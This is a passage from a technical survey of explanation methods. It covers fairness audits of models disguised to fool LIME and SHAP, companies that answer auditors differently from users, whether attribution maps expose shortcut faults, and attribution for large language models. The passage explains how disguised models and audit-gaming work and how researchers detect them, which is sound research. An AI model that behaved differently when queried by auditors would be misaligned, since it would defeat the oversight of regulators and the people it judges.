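A record at distance 1 from neighbours with the same decision and 3 from the others scores 0.75, which is unremarkable. With the distances reversed it scores 0.25, so the decision looks out of place. If a model follows one rule for real people and another for the explainer's artificial records, many of the artificial records should get low scores. The auditor compares the two sets of scores and raises an alarm if the gap between them exceeds a chosen limit. Carmichael and Scheirer measured these gaps:

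| | LIME, no disguise | LIME, disguised | SHAP, no disguise | SHAP, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

They report that the method caught every disguised model without a false alarm. With SHAP, this holds for any limit from 0.00 to 0.12, which leaves some room for error. With LIME, it holds only between 0.11 and 0.12, because an undisguised model on COMPAS scored almost as high as the disguised ones on Communities and Crime. LIME's artificial records are less realistic than SHAP's, so even an undisguised model's predictions on them look odd. An auditor would have to choose the limit before knowing which models were disguised, and results from three datasets don't show that 0.115 would work on a fourth.

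The same scores can also help repair an explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer discard artificial records whose decisions look out of place, generate replacements until they have enough ordinary ones, and run LIME or SHAP on those. They measured how highly the explanations ranked the features that the model really used. For LIME on COMPAS, disguising the model with two decoys lowered this measure from 0.31 to 0.10. The repair brought it back to 0.31 and returned race to the top features. The method did almost as well on COMPAS with a tenth of the training records.

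It mainly requires the auditor's records to resemble those of the people the model will judge. If the records come from another region or decade, the method may flag ordinary decisions and miss suspicious ones. The experiments also cover only one kind of disguise. An alarm would be a good reason to investigate because it would show that the model responds unusually to the explainer's queries, but it wouldn't show that the model discriminates.

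Other defences try to make the artificial records more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a version of SHAP that draws its background data from people similar to the applicant, and a version of LIME that follows rules written by someone who knows the data. Both reduced the deception, but the LIME version needs handwritten rules and works only with features that take separate values, such as yes or no. Conditional SHAP goes furthest in making the records realistic, but as the two equal columns showed, it can't distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses a perfect proxy.

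### Testing explanations on real records only

AXE, the test from Rawal and colleagues, uses real records rather than artificial ones. It checks whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's decision about a person from its decisions about similar people.

Rawal and colleagues applied AXE to ten disguised models like those Slack and colleagues had built, using the same three datasets. For each model, they compared an explanation that named the protected feature with explanations that named a decoy. AXE scored the true explanation higher all ten times, at 0.96 to 1.00 against 0.68 to 0.77 for the decoys. Two older measures, which change features and track how the output changes, did worse: one failed for three of the ten models and the other for seven. These measures rely on artificial records, so the disguise that distorts the explanation can also distort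 the test of that explanation.

AXE's perfect record on ten models is encouraging, but the test was easy. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, and the correct one always named the only feature that the model used on real people. A model that weighed race together with ten other features would be harder to predict from race alone. On Communities and Crime, explanations that named neither race nor a decoy scored up to 0.79, higher than the decoys. These other features presumably correlate with a community's racial make-up, and a closer proxy would score higher still.

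When the explanation consists of one protected feature, AXE measures how well the model's decisions can be predicted from that feature. In the postcode example, an auditor who knew only each applicant's race would predict 80 per cent of decisions correctly. The auditor can calculate this number without an explanation, using only the decisions and each applicant's race, and could simply compare the groups' approval rates with the same data.

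### Auditing outcomes instead of explanations

The most common comparison of this kind is *demographic parity*, which holds when the groups receive a favourable decision equally often. Slack and colleagues' biased models violated it completely, because race or sex determined every decision. The violation would have been hard to miss even in the disguised versions. Suppose a disguised model matches the biased one on 75 per cent of decisions in each of two groups. One group then gets the favourable outcome 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, a gap of 50 points. Anyone who counted a few dozen real decisions in each group would notice it.

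Smaller gaps in approval rates take more data to detect. An auditor needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 50 and 45 per cent. The auditor also has to know or estimate each person's race or sex.

Outcomes and explanations reveal different things, as a few kinds of lending model show:

| What the model does with real applicants | Interventional SHAP score for race | Approval rates |
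|---|---|---|
| reads race and favours one group | not zero | differ |
| reads race and sets separate cut-offs that equalize approvals | not zero | equal |
| reads race, but not when it answers artificial queries | can be close to zero | differ |
| reads a postcode that tracks race | zero | differ |
| reads only income, which differs between the groups | zero | differ |

The model with separate cut-offs is the best argument for looking at attributions. It applies a different standard to each group, but a demographic parity test would not detect this because the outcomes are equal. Interventional SHAP usually would, if nobody had disguised the model. A clearly nonzero score for race is fairly good evidence that the model uses it, because an exact interventional calculation always gives a score of zero to a feature the model doesn't use. A score of zero is much weaker evidence that the model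 doesn't use race.

Neither audit distinguishes the last two models, because race gets a score of zero in both models and both produce unequal approval rates. To decide whether a postcode is a proxy for race or a legitimate measure of risk, someone has to ask why it predicts repayment and whether the lender could do without it. The same questions apply to income, and the answers depend partly on law and policy.

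Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a preprint that surveys more than 300 publications, share the concern about equal outcomes. In their example, two applicants who differ only in their protected group both get a loan, but the model penalizes one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. They also argue that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair, because this would require causal assumptions that the observed data can't supply. The examples in the table support their claim about certification, but an attribution may still reveal that a model is unfair.

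### Audits that a company can prepare for

Counting outcomes works only if the auditor sees the decisions people actually receive. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, so a company can give the auditor different answers than it gives its users. They cite a study of Facebook's recommendations whose critics later found that the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the research.

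An auditor who knows something about the right answers could try to catch such a company by accepting the model only if its answers look both fair and plausible for the task. This doesn't help if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible. Some set of answers must be both fair and plausible, or no model could pass the audit, and the company can give those answers. A public benchmark is therefore useless for this purpose.

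A private set of labelled cases is more useful, because a company that changes its answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes. Suppose an auditor has the records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 from each group, and knows who repaid. The company's real model approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. To equalize the approval rates, the company has to change at least 100 answers. If those answers were right as often as the rest, changing them adds 90 errors and removes 10, which raises the error rate to about 18 per cent. The auditor would catch this with an error limit of 15 per cent, but not with a limit of 20 per cent.

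The right limit depends on how predictable the outcome is. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits on two datasets: American census data, where the outcome was employment and the protected feature was race, and photographs of celebrities, where the protected feature was sex. Companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Larger audits, of up to 5,000 cases, reduced this to zero when the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling. Good models make few errors on that task, so the auditor can be strict. In the other three settings, some unfairness stayed hidden however many cases the auditor used. Loan repayment is probably closer to these harder tasks, and a lender only learns whether the people it lent to repaid.

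In the same theory, the chance of catching a manipulated model falls to zero if the auditor's own labels show no difference between the groups, because fair answers then fit those labels. The method works best where the true outcomes differ between groups, because a company that equalizes approval rates must then give some answers that are visibly wrong. These results assume that the company sees all the auditor's cases before answering any. An auditor who submits them one at a time, as an ordinary user would, should be harder to deceive.

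A company can also pass the audit honestly and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much this could matter if the new model has to repeat its earlier answers on the audited records but may answer as it likes elsewhere. Let $N$ be the number of records whose answers the company could change to widen the gap, $B$ the number of records the auditor may check, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. However the auditor chooses the records, the company can increase the gap by at least

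$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\ 0\right\}$$

Suppose a model approves half the people in each of two groups of 1,000. The company could create a gap in approval rates by rejecting the 500 approved members of one group and approving the 500 rejected members of the other, so $N$ is 1,000. After an audit of 200 records, the company could still create a gap of 80 percentage points. An audit of 500 would lower this to 50 points, and only an audit of 1,000 well-chosen records would prevent any gap.

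The formula describes the worst case, in which a company can deploy any pattern of decisions and wants the largest possible gap. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary logistic regression or neural networks, the gaps were smaller than the formula gives. Choosing records close to the model's decision boundary also worked better than choosing them at random. But earlier work had shown that for sufficiently flexible models, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling.

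Both papers concern audits in which the company answers the auditor's questions. It is harder for the company to switch models if the auditor instead samples decisions that real applicants have received, and keeps doing so after the model is approved. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call for continuous audits for this reason. They also mention cryptographic methods that would let a company prove its answers come from the model it claims to use, but these methods need the company's cooperation and are not yet widely used. Without such proof, the auditor has to get the decisions from applicants or trust that the lender's records are complete.

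## Do attributions help people find a model's faults?

Attributions can help people find a model's faults, mainly when they already suspect a particular fault or test what a map shows by changing the input. An engineer testing her own model can do both, since nobody is trying to deceive her and she can run the model as often as she likes. But in controlled studies, attributions gave little help to people who didn't know what to look for.

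### The watermark on the horse pictures

The best-known success comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They examined two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture as a long list of statistics. Both recognised horses well. The researchers used LRP to make heat maps for both.

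For one picture, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision became much weaker, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

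Researchers call this a *Clever Hans* fault, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see a face.

The map suggested the fault, and cutting and pasting the tag confirmed it. Without the map, probably nobody would have thought to test the tag, because people rarely look through ten thousand training pictures.

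Reading maps one at a time is slow too, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also built SpRAy, a program that groups similar maps. It sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. SpRAy also led them to a fault in the neural network, which recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed the fault when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

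### Would the watermark have stood out anyway?

A watermark is bright and has sharp edges, so a map might highlight it whatever the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the data. In one, a translucent watermark covered part of 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUC as a percentage:

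| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92 | 79 | 86 |
| On half of each | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| None | 85 | 87 | 90 |

The networks in the first row had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, and their performance dropped by 13 points when the watermark no longer indicated one. An attribution method that can expose such a shortcut should give the watermark a much higher score for these networks than for the others.

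Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means that a watermark covering a tenth of the picture receives a fifth of the total importance. They tested five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks), DeconvNet and two forms of LRP. For all three groups of networks, the ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent.

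The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in this value, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been mostly on dogs or on half of each class during training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The watermark's importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them performed about as well. But with Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP, watermarked areas now got lower scores than the same areas without a watermark. This is probably because these methods multiply by the input, and the watermark's pixels now had smaller values. DeconvNet and the other form of LRP still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

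Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the picture dominate the maps, largely regardless of the model. This is somewhat too strong, because they took absolute values, which discarded any difference in sign between a watermark that counts towards "dog" and one that counts against it. The maps may also have been partly faithful for networks that had never seen a watermark, since adding watermarks lowered those networks' AUC from 90 to 87. The experiment covers only one type of network, with the methods' default settings. Visibility alone also can't explain the horse pictures, where the neural network's map did not focus on the tag.

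Even so, an engineer who saw the watermark highlighted would have suspected a shortcut in all three groups and been wrong about two. Adding and removing the watermark, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag, should distinguish the groups.

### Features that help without being informative

A model can depend on a feature that says nothing about the answer. Suppose the target is a signal $s$, and the model has two inputs, one of which is pure noise:

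$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$. Its gradient is $(1, -1)$, so its output is as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about $s$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a *suppressor* because the model uses it to remove noise from $x_1$.

For example, a model could estimate a lorry's load by subtracting its empty weight from its total weight. Suppose lorries weigh 7 tonnes empty and carry 5 tonnes on average, and heavier lorries carry no more than lighter ones. For a lorry that weighs 10 tonnes empty and carries 5 tonnes, interventional SHAP gives the total weight a score of +3 and the empty weight a score of −3. Both scores are large, although the estimated load is average.

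These scores are faithful because the model does use the empty weight. But an engineer looking for shortcuts might see −3 beside empty weight, which doesn't predict loads, and delete that column. The original model predicted loads perfectly, but if loads and empty weights vary equally, the best linear model using total weight alone would explain only half the variation in loads. She could avoid this mistake by also checking whether empty weight predicts the load on its own.

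A network might use the visible parts of a watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, which is an example of suppression. Clark and colleagues expected suppression to raise the watermark's importance for networks trained with it on half the images in each class. But networks that had never seen a watermark gave it more importance than these networks did, so suppression was not the main cause of their results. They point out that suppression also affects fairness audits. A model that predicts reoffending might use race only to remove its influence on other features, and an attribution alone can't distinguish this from discrimination.

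### Planted faults

Researchers test whether explanations help people by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with LIME in 2016. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures chosen so that every wolf stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

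This is a real benefit, but the fault was easy to see once LIME had highlighted the snow. The study also asked the same students twice and had no comparison group, so some may have changed their minds just because they were asked again.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods on more kinds of fault. In one test, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network labelled 97 per cent of backgrounds with the matching animal even when no animal was present, so it had learned to rely on the background.

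The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that gave all the importance to the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods, and below 0.08 for two variants of SmoothGrad. With a more lenient target, it ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. But the lenient target was based partly on each method's own map of the background without the animal, so some similarity was inevitable. Also, unless a sound network's maps would score clearly lower, such scores don't show that a method can detect the shortcut.

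The maps were less useful for finding training pictures with wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the pictures, then compared the map for a mislabelled picture with the map for the same picture from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99, so a person would see little difference.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and the maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

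| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rated the model that relied on the background two points lower than the sound one when shown gradients or SmoothGrad, but gave both the same median rating when shown integrated gradients. For all three methods, most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

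Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. Wrong predictions also led them to reject a model with a randomized top layer and one tested on unfamiliar breeds. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of task may have encouraged participants to rely on predictions. In medicine or lending, people often can't tell from a prediction whether it is right, so they would need more help from the explanation.

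*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current debugging tests might not transfer to real use, and proposes a shared collection of faulty models and datasets.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) next studied whether explanations reveal a fault that the user doesn't already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

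To check that a model had learned the fault, they added the signal to new pictures and calculated

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[\text{answer with the signal} = j \;\big|\; \text{answer without it} \neq j\big]$$

where $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for all the signals and classes. They then compared maps in three ways:

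| Comparison | What high similarity means |
|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged picture, with a mask of the tag | the map reveals the fault |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged picture | a user who sees only such pictures gets no warning |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of a tagged picture | a user may suspect the sound model |

The maps could reveal a visible signal, such as the tag or the stripes, if the user already knew about it and examined pictures that contained it. They were less effective for blur, which affects a whole region without adding an object to highlight. The methods also highlighted the signal when the model didn't use it. On pictures without the signal, they did not reliably distinguish faulty models from sound ones.

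Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog classifiers. Only some were told about possible spurious signals. The study compared SmoothGrad with predictions alone, with a method that ranks influential training pictures, and with TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user has defined, such as stripes.

None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been told about possible signals. Among those who had, only TCAV helped, and only when the signals were visible. SmoothGrad didn't help even the participants who knew what to look for, although the measurements had shown that attribution maps can reveal a known, visible fault.

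Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity between maps is a poor measure of whether they reveal a fault. In an artificial test, they compared maps that pointed perfectly to the fault with maps of pure noise. The measure for unsuspected faults hardly distinguished the two, giving the perfect maps 0.991 and the noise 0.996.

Instead, they trained a second network to tell from a heat map whether it came from a faulty model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. The second network's accuracy on the unseen models was well above the 50 per cent expected by chance:

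| Planted signal | All pictures | Without the signal, from its usual class | Without the signal, from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Stripe | 83% | 90% | 69% |
| Noise | 72% | 86% | 61% |

Maps can therefore contain evidence of a fault even when the picture does not contain the signal. Cardozo and colleagues found that people often can't see this evidence, which is consistent with SpRAy's success in finding the padding fault in maps that people had already examined.

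However, the second network learned from 70 models already known to have the fault it was meant to detect. An engineer who has one model and doesn't suspect a particular fault has no such examples. The study shows that the maps contain useful information, but not how to use them to find an unknown fault.

### Heat maps of chest X-rays

Medical researchers often check maps against areas marked by doctors. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located abnormalities. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

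Larger models have not solved this problem. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 models with between 7 and 303 million parameters, using five attribution methods. If the marked area contained $K$ pixels, they took the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the map and calculated the share that fell inside it. On average, a random ranking would score the marked area's share of the picture, which gives a useful comparison:

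| Pictures | Marked area as share of picture | Share of top pixels inside it | Models' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 20–38% | 0.98–1.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 29–46% | 0.85–1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 1–3% | 0.77–0.87 |

For collapsed lungs, the maps performed close to random rankings, although the models classified the X-rays fairly well. Cedro and Chlebus made 90 comparisons between models of different sizes. The largest model did best in 11, a smaller one matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were small.

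A low score doesn't show whether the map or the model is at fault. Clark and colleagues mention models that rely on chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A faithful map of such a model would highlight the tube and might score zero. The score measures only plausibility, so a radiologist still has to test what the model uses. Cedro and Chlebus also suggest that the very small marked areas make the scores sensitive to slight errors in location.

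### Clinicians and data scientists

A map that misses the abnormality could still be useful if it warned a clinician not to trust the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this in a randomized study of 457 American hospital clinicians. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one that, for example, gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half the participants also saw heat maps over the chest X-rays.

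Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The models changed it as follows:

| Model shown | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is compatible with no benefit, but also with the maps preventing more than half of the damage. The clinicians were judging written cases, and might behave differently with real patients. A heat map is also poorly suited to exposing this bias, because it can show where on an X-ray the model found evidence, but not that the patient's age decided the answer.

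People who build models can misread attributions too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another interpretability tool to look for problems in data and models, then surveyed 197 more. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Adebayo and colleagues describe two other user studies that found limited benefits. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them little help in predicting its answers for new pictures. A large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found attribution maps no more effective than showing people similar pictures from the training data. An engineer could therefore try similar examples alongside attributions, or instead of them.

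### Correcting a model through its maps

Once an engineer has found a shortcut, she could try to remove it by training the model to produce better maps. In *explanation-guided learning*, she marks the relevant part of each training picture and penalizes the model for attributions elsewhere:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Here $L_{\text{prediction}}$ measures wrong answers, $L_{\text{explanation}}$ measures how far the map departs from the marked area, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

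In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this changes what the model uses. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole picture. They then measured accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer predicted the answer.

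Penalizing the maps increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Training the model on extra pictures that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the same test. The extra pictures helped most with the square and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. They helped less with the tint, which remained on the clothing after the background was removed.

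The maps can also improve more than the model does. In one experiment, the researchers combined map penalties with changes to the training pictures to remove a strong dependence on the coloured square. The model became more accurate and relied more on the clothing, which its maps also highlighted more. But the new maps scored lower than the old ones on a test of faithfulness that altered highly ranked pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps' emphasis on the clothing had increased more than the model's reliance on it, so the maps partly hid the model's remaining dependence on the square.

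An engineer who has trained a model on the maps can't treat better-looking maps as independent evidence that she has fixed the fault. She can test the model on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone, as Dembinsky and colleagues did, to see which it still recognises.

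## Do the results carry over to large language models?

The main requirement behind the randomization test is that an explanation of what a model has learned must depend on what it has learned, and this applies to large language models too. The results for particular methods transfer less well, because language models differ from image classifiers and credit-scoring models in their inputs, their outputs and often in who can see their weights.

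A large language model is a neural network, usually of a design called a *transformer*, trained to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The features are the prompt's tokens, and one answer may contain hundreds of predictions. To get a single number to explain, researchers can fix the answer $y$ and add up the log-probabilities of its $M$ tokens:

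$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<j}$ is the part of the answer before token $j$.

This total can hide where a word came from. Suppose a doctor's note in the prompt mentions amoxicillin, and the answer names the drug three times. Deleting the drug's name from the note makes the first mention in the answer much less likely but hardly changes the other two, because the model still receives the answer's earlier words, including the name.

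### What happens when a word is missing

Deleting a word can also change a sentence's meaning or make it nonsensical. If "not" is deleted from "She is not allergic to penicillin", the sentence is still fluent but means the opposite. Deleting "allergic" instead makes it ungrammatical, and the model's output may change simply because the text is odd.

Long prompts also repeat information. Suppose a note and a letter both record a penicillin allergy. The model gives the right warning with probability 0.9 if the prompt includes either document or both, and 0.1 if it includes neither. Leaving out one document at a time doesn't change the probability, so both score zero, while their Shapley values are 0.4 each. The zeros don't show that the documents were unused, since the model needs at least one of them to give the right warning reliably.

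Models can also write plausible text from what they learned in training, which causes a similar problem. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this limited the effect of removing sentences, whichever method chose them. A small effect may therefore mean that the model did not use a sentence or that it could write plausible text without it.

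*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated family of changes to the input. *Validity* requires the changes themselves to be suitable, so if they mask words, the model must have seen masked text in training. By this standard, gradients fail on agreement because they measure the effects of tiny changes, whereas users want to know about whole words. Methods that delete or blank out words usually fail on validity. Training on masked text would fix this, but only for new models.

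### Access and cost

The available methods depend on what the model's owner discloses. With the weights, a researcher can compute gradients. *Gradient times input* multiplies each number in a token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token, by its gradient and adds up the products to get the token's score. If the owner discloses only the probabilities of a supplied answer, a researcher can still use occlusion, which removes or masks tokens. The related method ReAgent replaces each token with plausible alternatives, which makes the inputs more natural, but each score then depends on the alternatives used. A researcher who sees only text has to generate new answers and compare them with the original.

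Take a prompt of 500 tokens in 25 sentences and an answer of 200 tokens. The definitions of the methods imply these costs:

| Access | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gradient × input, whole answer | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Weights | Gradient × input, each answer token separately | 1 forward and 200 backward passes |
| Weights | Integrated gradients with 50 steps, whole answer | 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
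| Probabilities | Occlusion of each token | 501 scoring calls |
| Probabilities | Occlusion of each sentence | 26 scoring calls |
| Probabilities | Exact Shapley values for sentences | about 34 million scoring calls |
| Text only | Occlusion of each sentence, 10 answers per prompt | 260 generated answers |

A scoring call processes the prompt and the fixed answer together, which is much quicker than generating 200 tokens one by one. Text-only access also gives noisy estimates when the model chooses its words at random. If a warning appears in half the answers, an estimate of that rate from ten answers has a standard error of 0.16. Ten answers per prompt are therefore too few to reliably detect a sentence that raises the chance of a warning from 40 to 50 per cent.

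### Faithfulness tests in 2025 and 2026

Most recent tests adapt pixel flipping to text. They remove the top-ranked tokens and check how far the answer's probability falls, or keep only those tokens and check how much of it remains. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does both by replacing token embeddings with zeros and measuring the probability of the correct next token. It tests models from GPT-2 Large to Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. A zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so the test has the same weakness as blacking out pixels.

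*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares attribution methods, including gradient times input, occlusion and ReAgent, on six language models. It uses four measures of faithfulness and two ways of generating the answer, but only seven prompts, which are too few to show which method works best on prompts in general.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes a method called CAGE for answers that contain several steps of reasoning. Suppose tickets cost £12 and parking costs £5, and someone asks for the price of three tickets with parking. The model writes "36" and then "41". If 70 per cent of the attribution for "41" goes to "36" and 30 per cent to the parking charge, the ticket price in the prompt seems irrelevant. A graph can trace "36" back to its sources. If "36" depends equally on "12" and "three", each of them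 gets 35 per cent of the attribution for "41".

The researchers applied CAGE to five existing attribution methods and compared the results with direct attributions from the same methods. They removed parts of the input in order of importance and measured the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area counts as a more faithful attribution.

| Data | Models | Average improvement | Largest improvement |
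|---|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA and Facts | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B | 11% | 30% |
| Math | Llama 3 3B and 8B, Qwen 3 4B and 8B | 16% | 37% |

CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on MorehopQA and Facts. The comparisons share models, examples and the same basic test, so they are far from independent. The improvement is also relative, and a method that beats a poor baseline by 11 per cent can still miss much of what the model uses. But the consistent results are fairly good evidence that attributions for long answers should account for the model's own earlier words.

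The way a test removes text can favour some attribution methods over others. In a *soft* test, each token's score determines how much of that token is kept. Suppose one method gives one token out of ten a score of 1 and the rest 0, while another gives all ten 0.5. The second method keeps five times as much of the text, so it may preserve the answer better even though it hasn't identified which tokens matter. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text.

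The results also depend on how researchers compare outputs. In the sentence-level study, simple string matching and a version of LIME did better when the researchers measured cosine similarity, because these methods selected sentences that shared words with the answer. String matching did well even though it doesn't need to query the model once the answer exists. Similarly, the edge detector imitated saliency maps without using a network. The study also used a second model to judge whether the new text entails the original sentence, a test that depends less directly on shared wording.

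### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers also study a language model's internal activity. Each layer represents a token by a list of numbers, its *activations*, and a single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* approximates the list $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a much larger collection:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a constant, and $z_j$ measures how strongly that direction is present. Most $z_j$ are zero for any one token. Researchers call each $z_j$ a *latent* and hope it stands for a recognisable concept, such as economic development.

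There are too many latents to describe by hand, so another language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description. To score the description, researchers mark tokens in new passages and ask a language model which markings fit the description. A high AUC suggests that the description predicts when the latent is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomization test to this procedure. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activity of five versions:

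- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector every time a token appeared.

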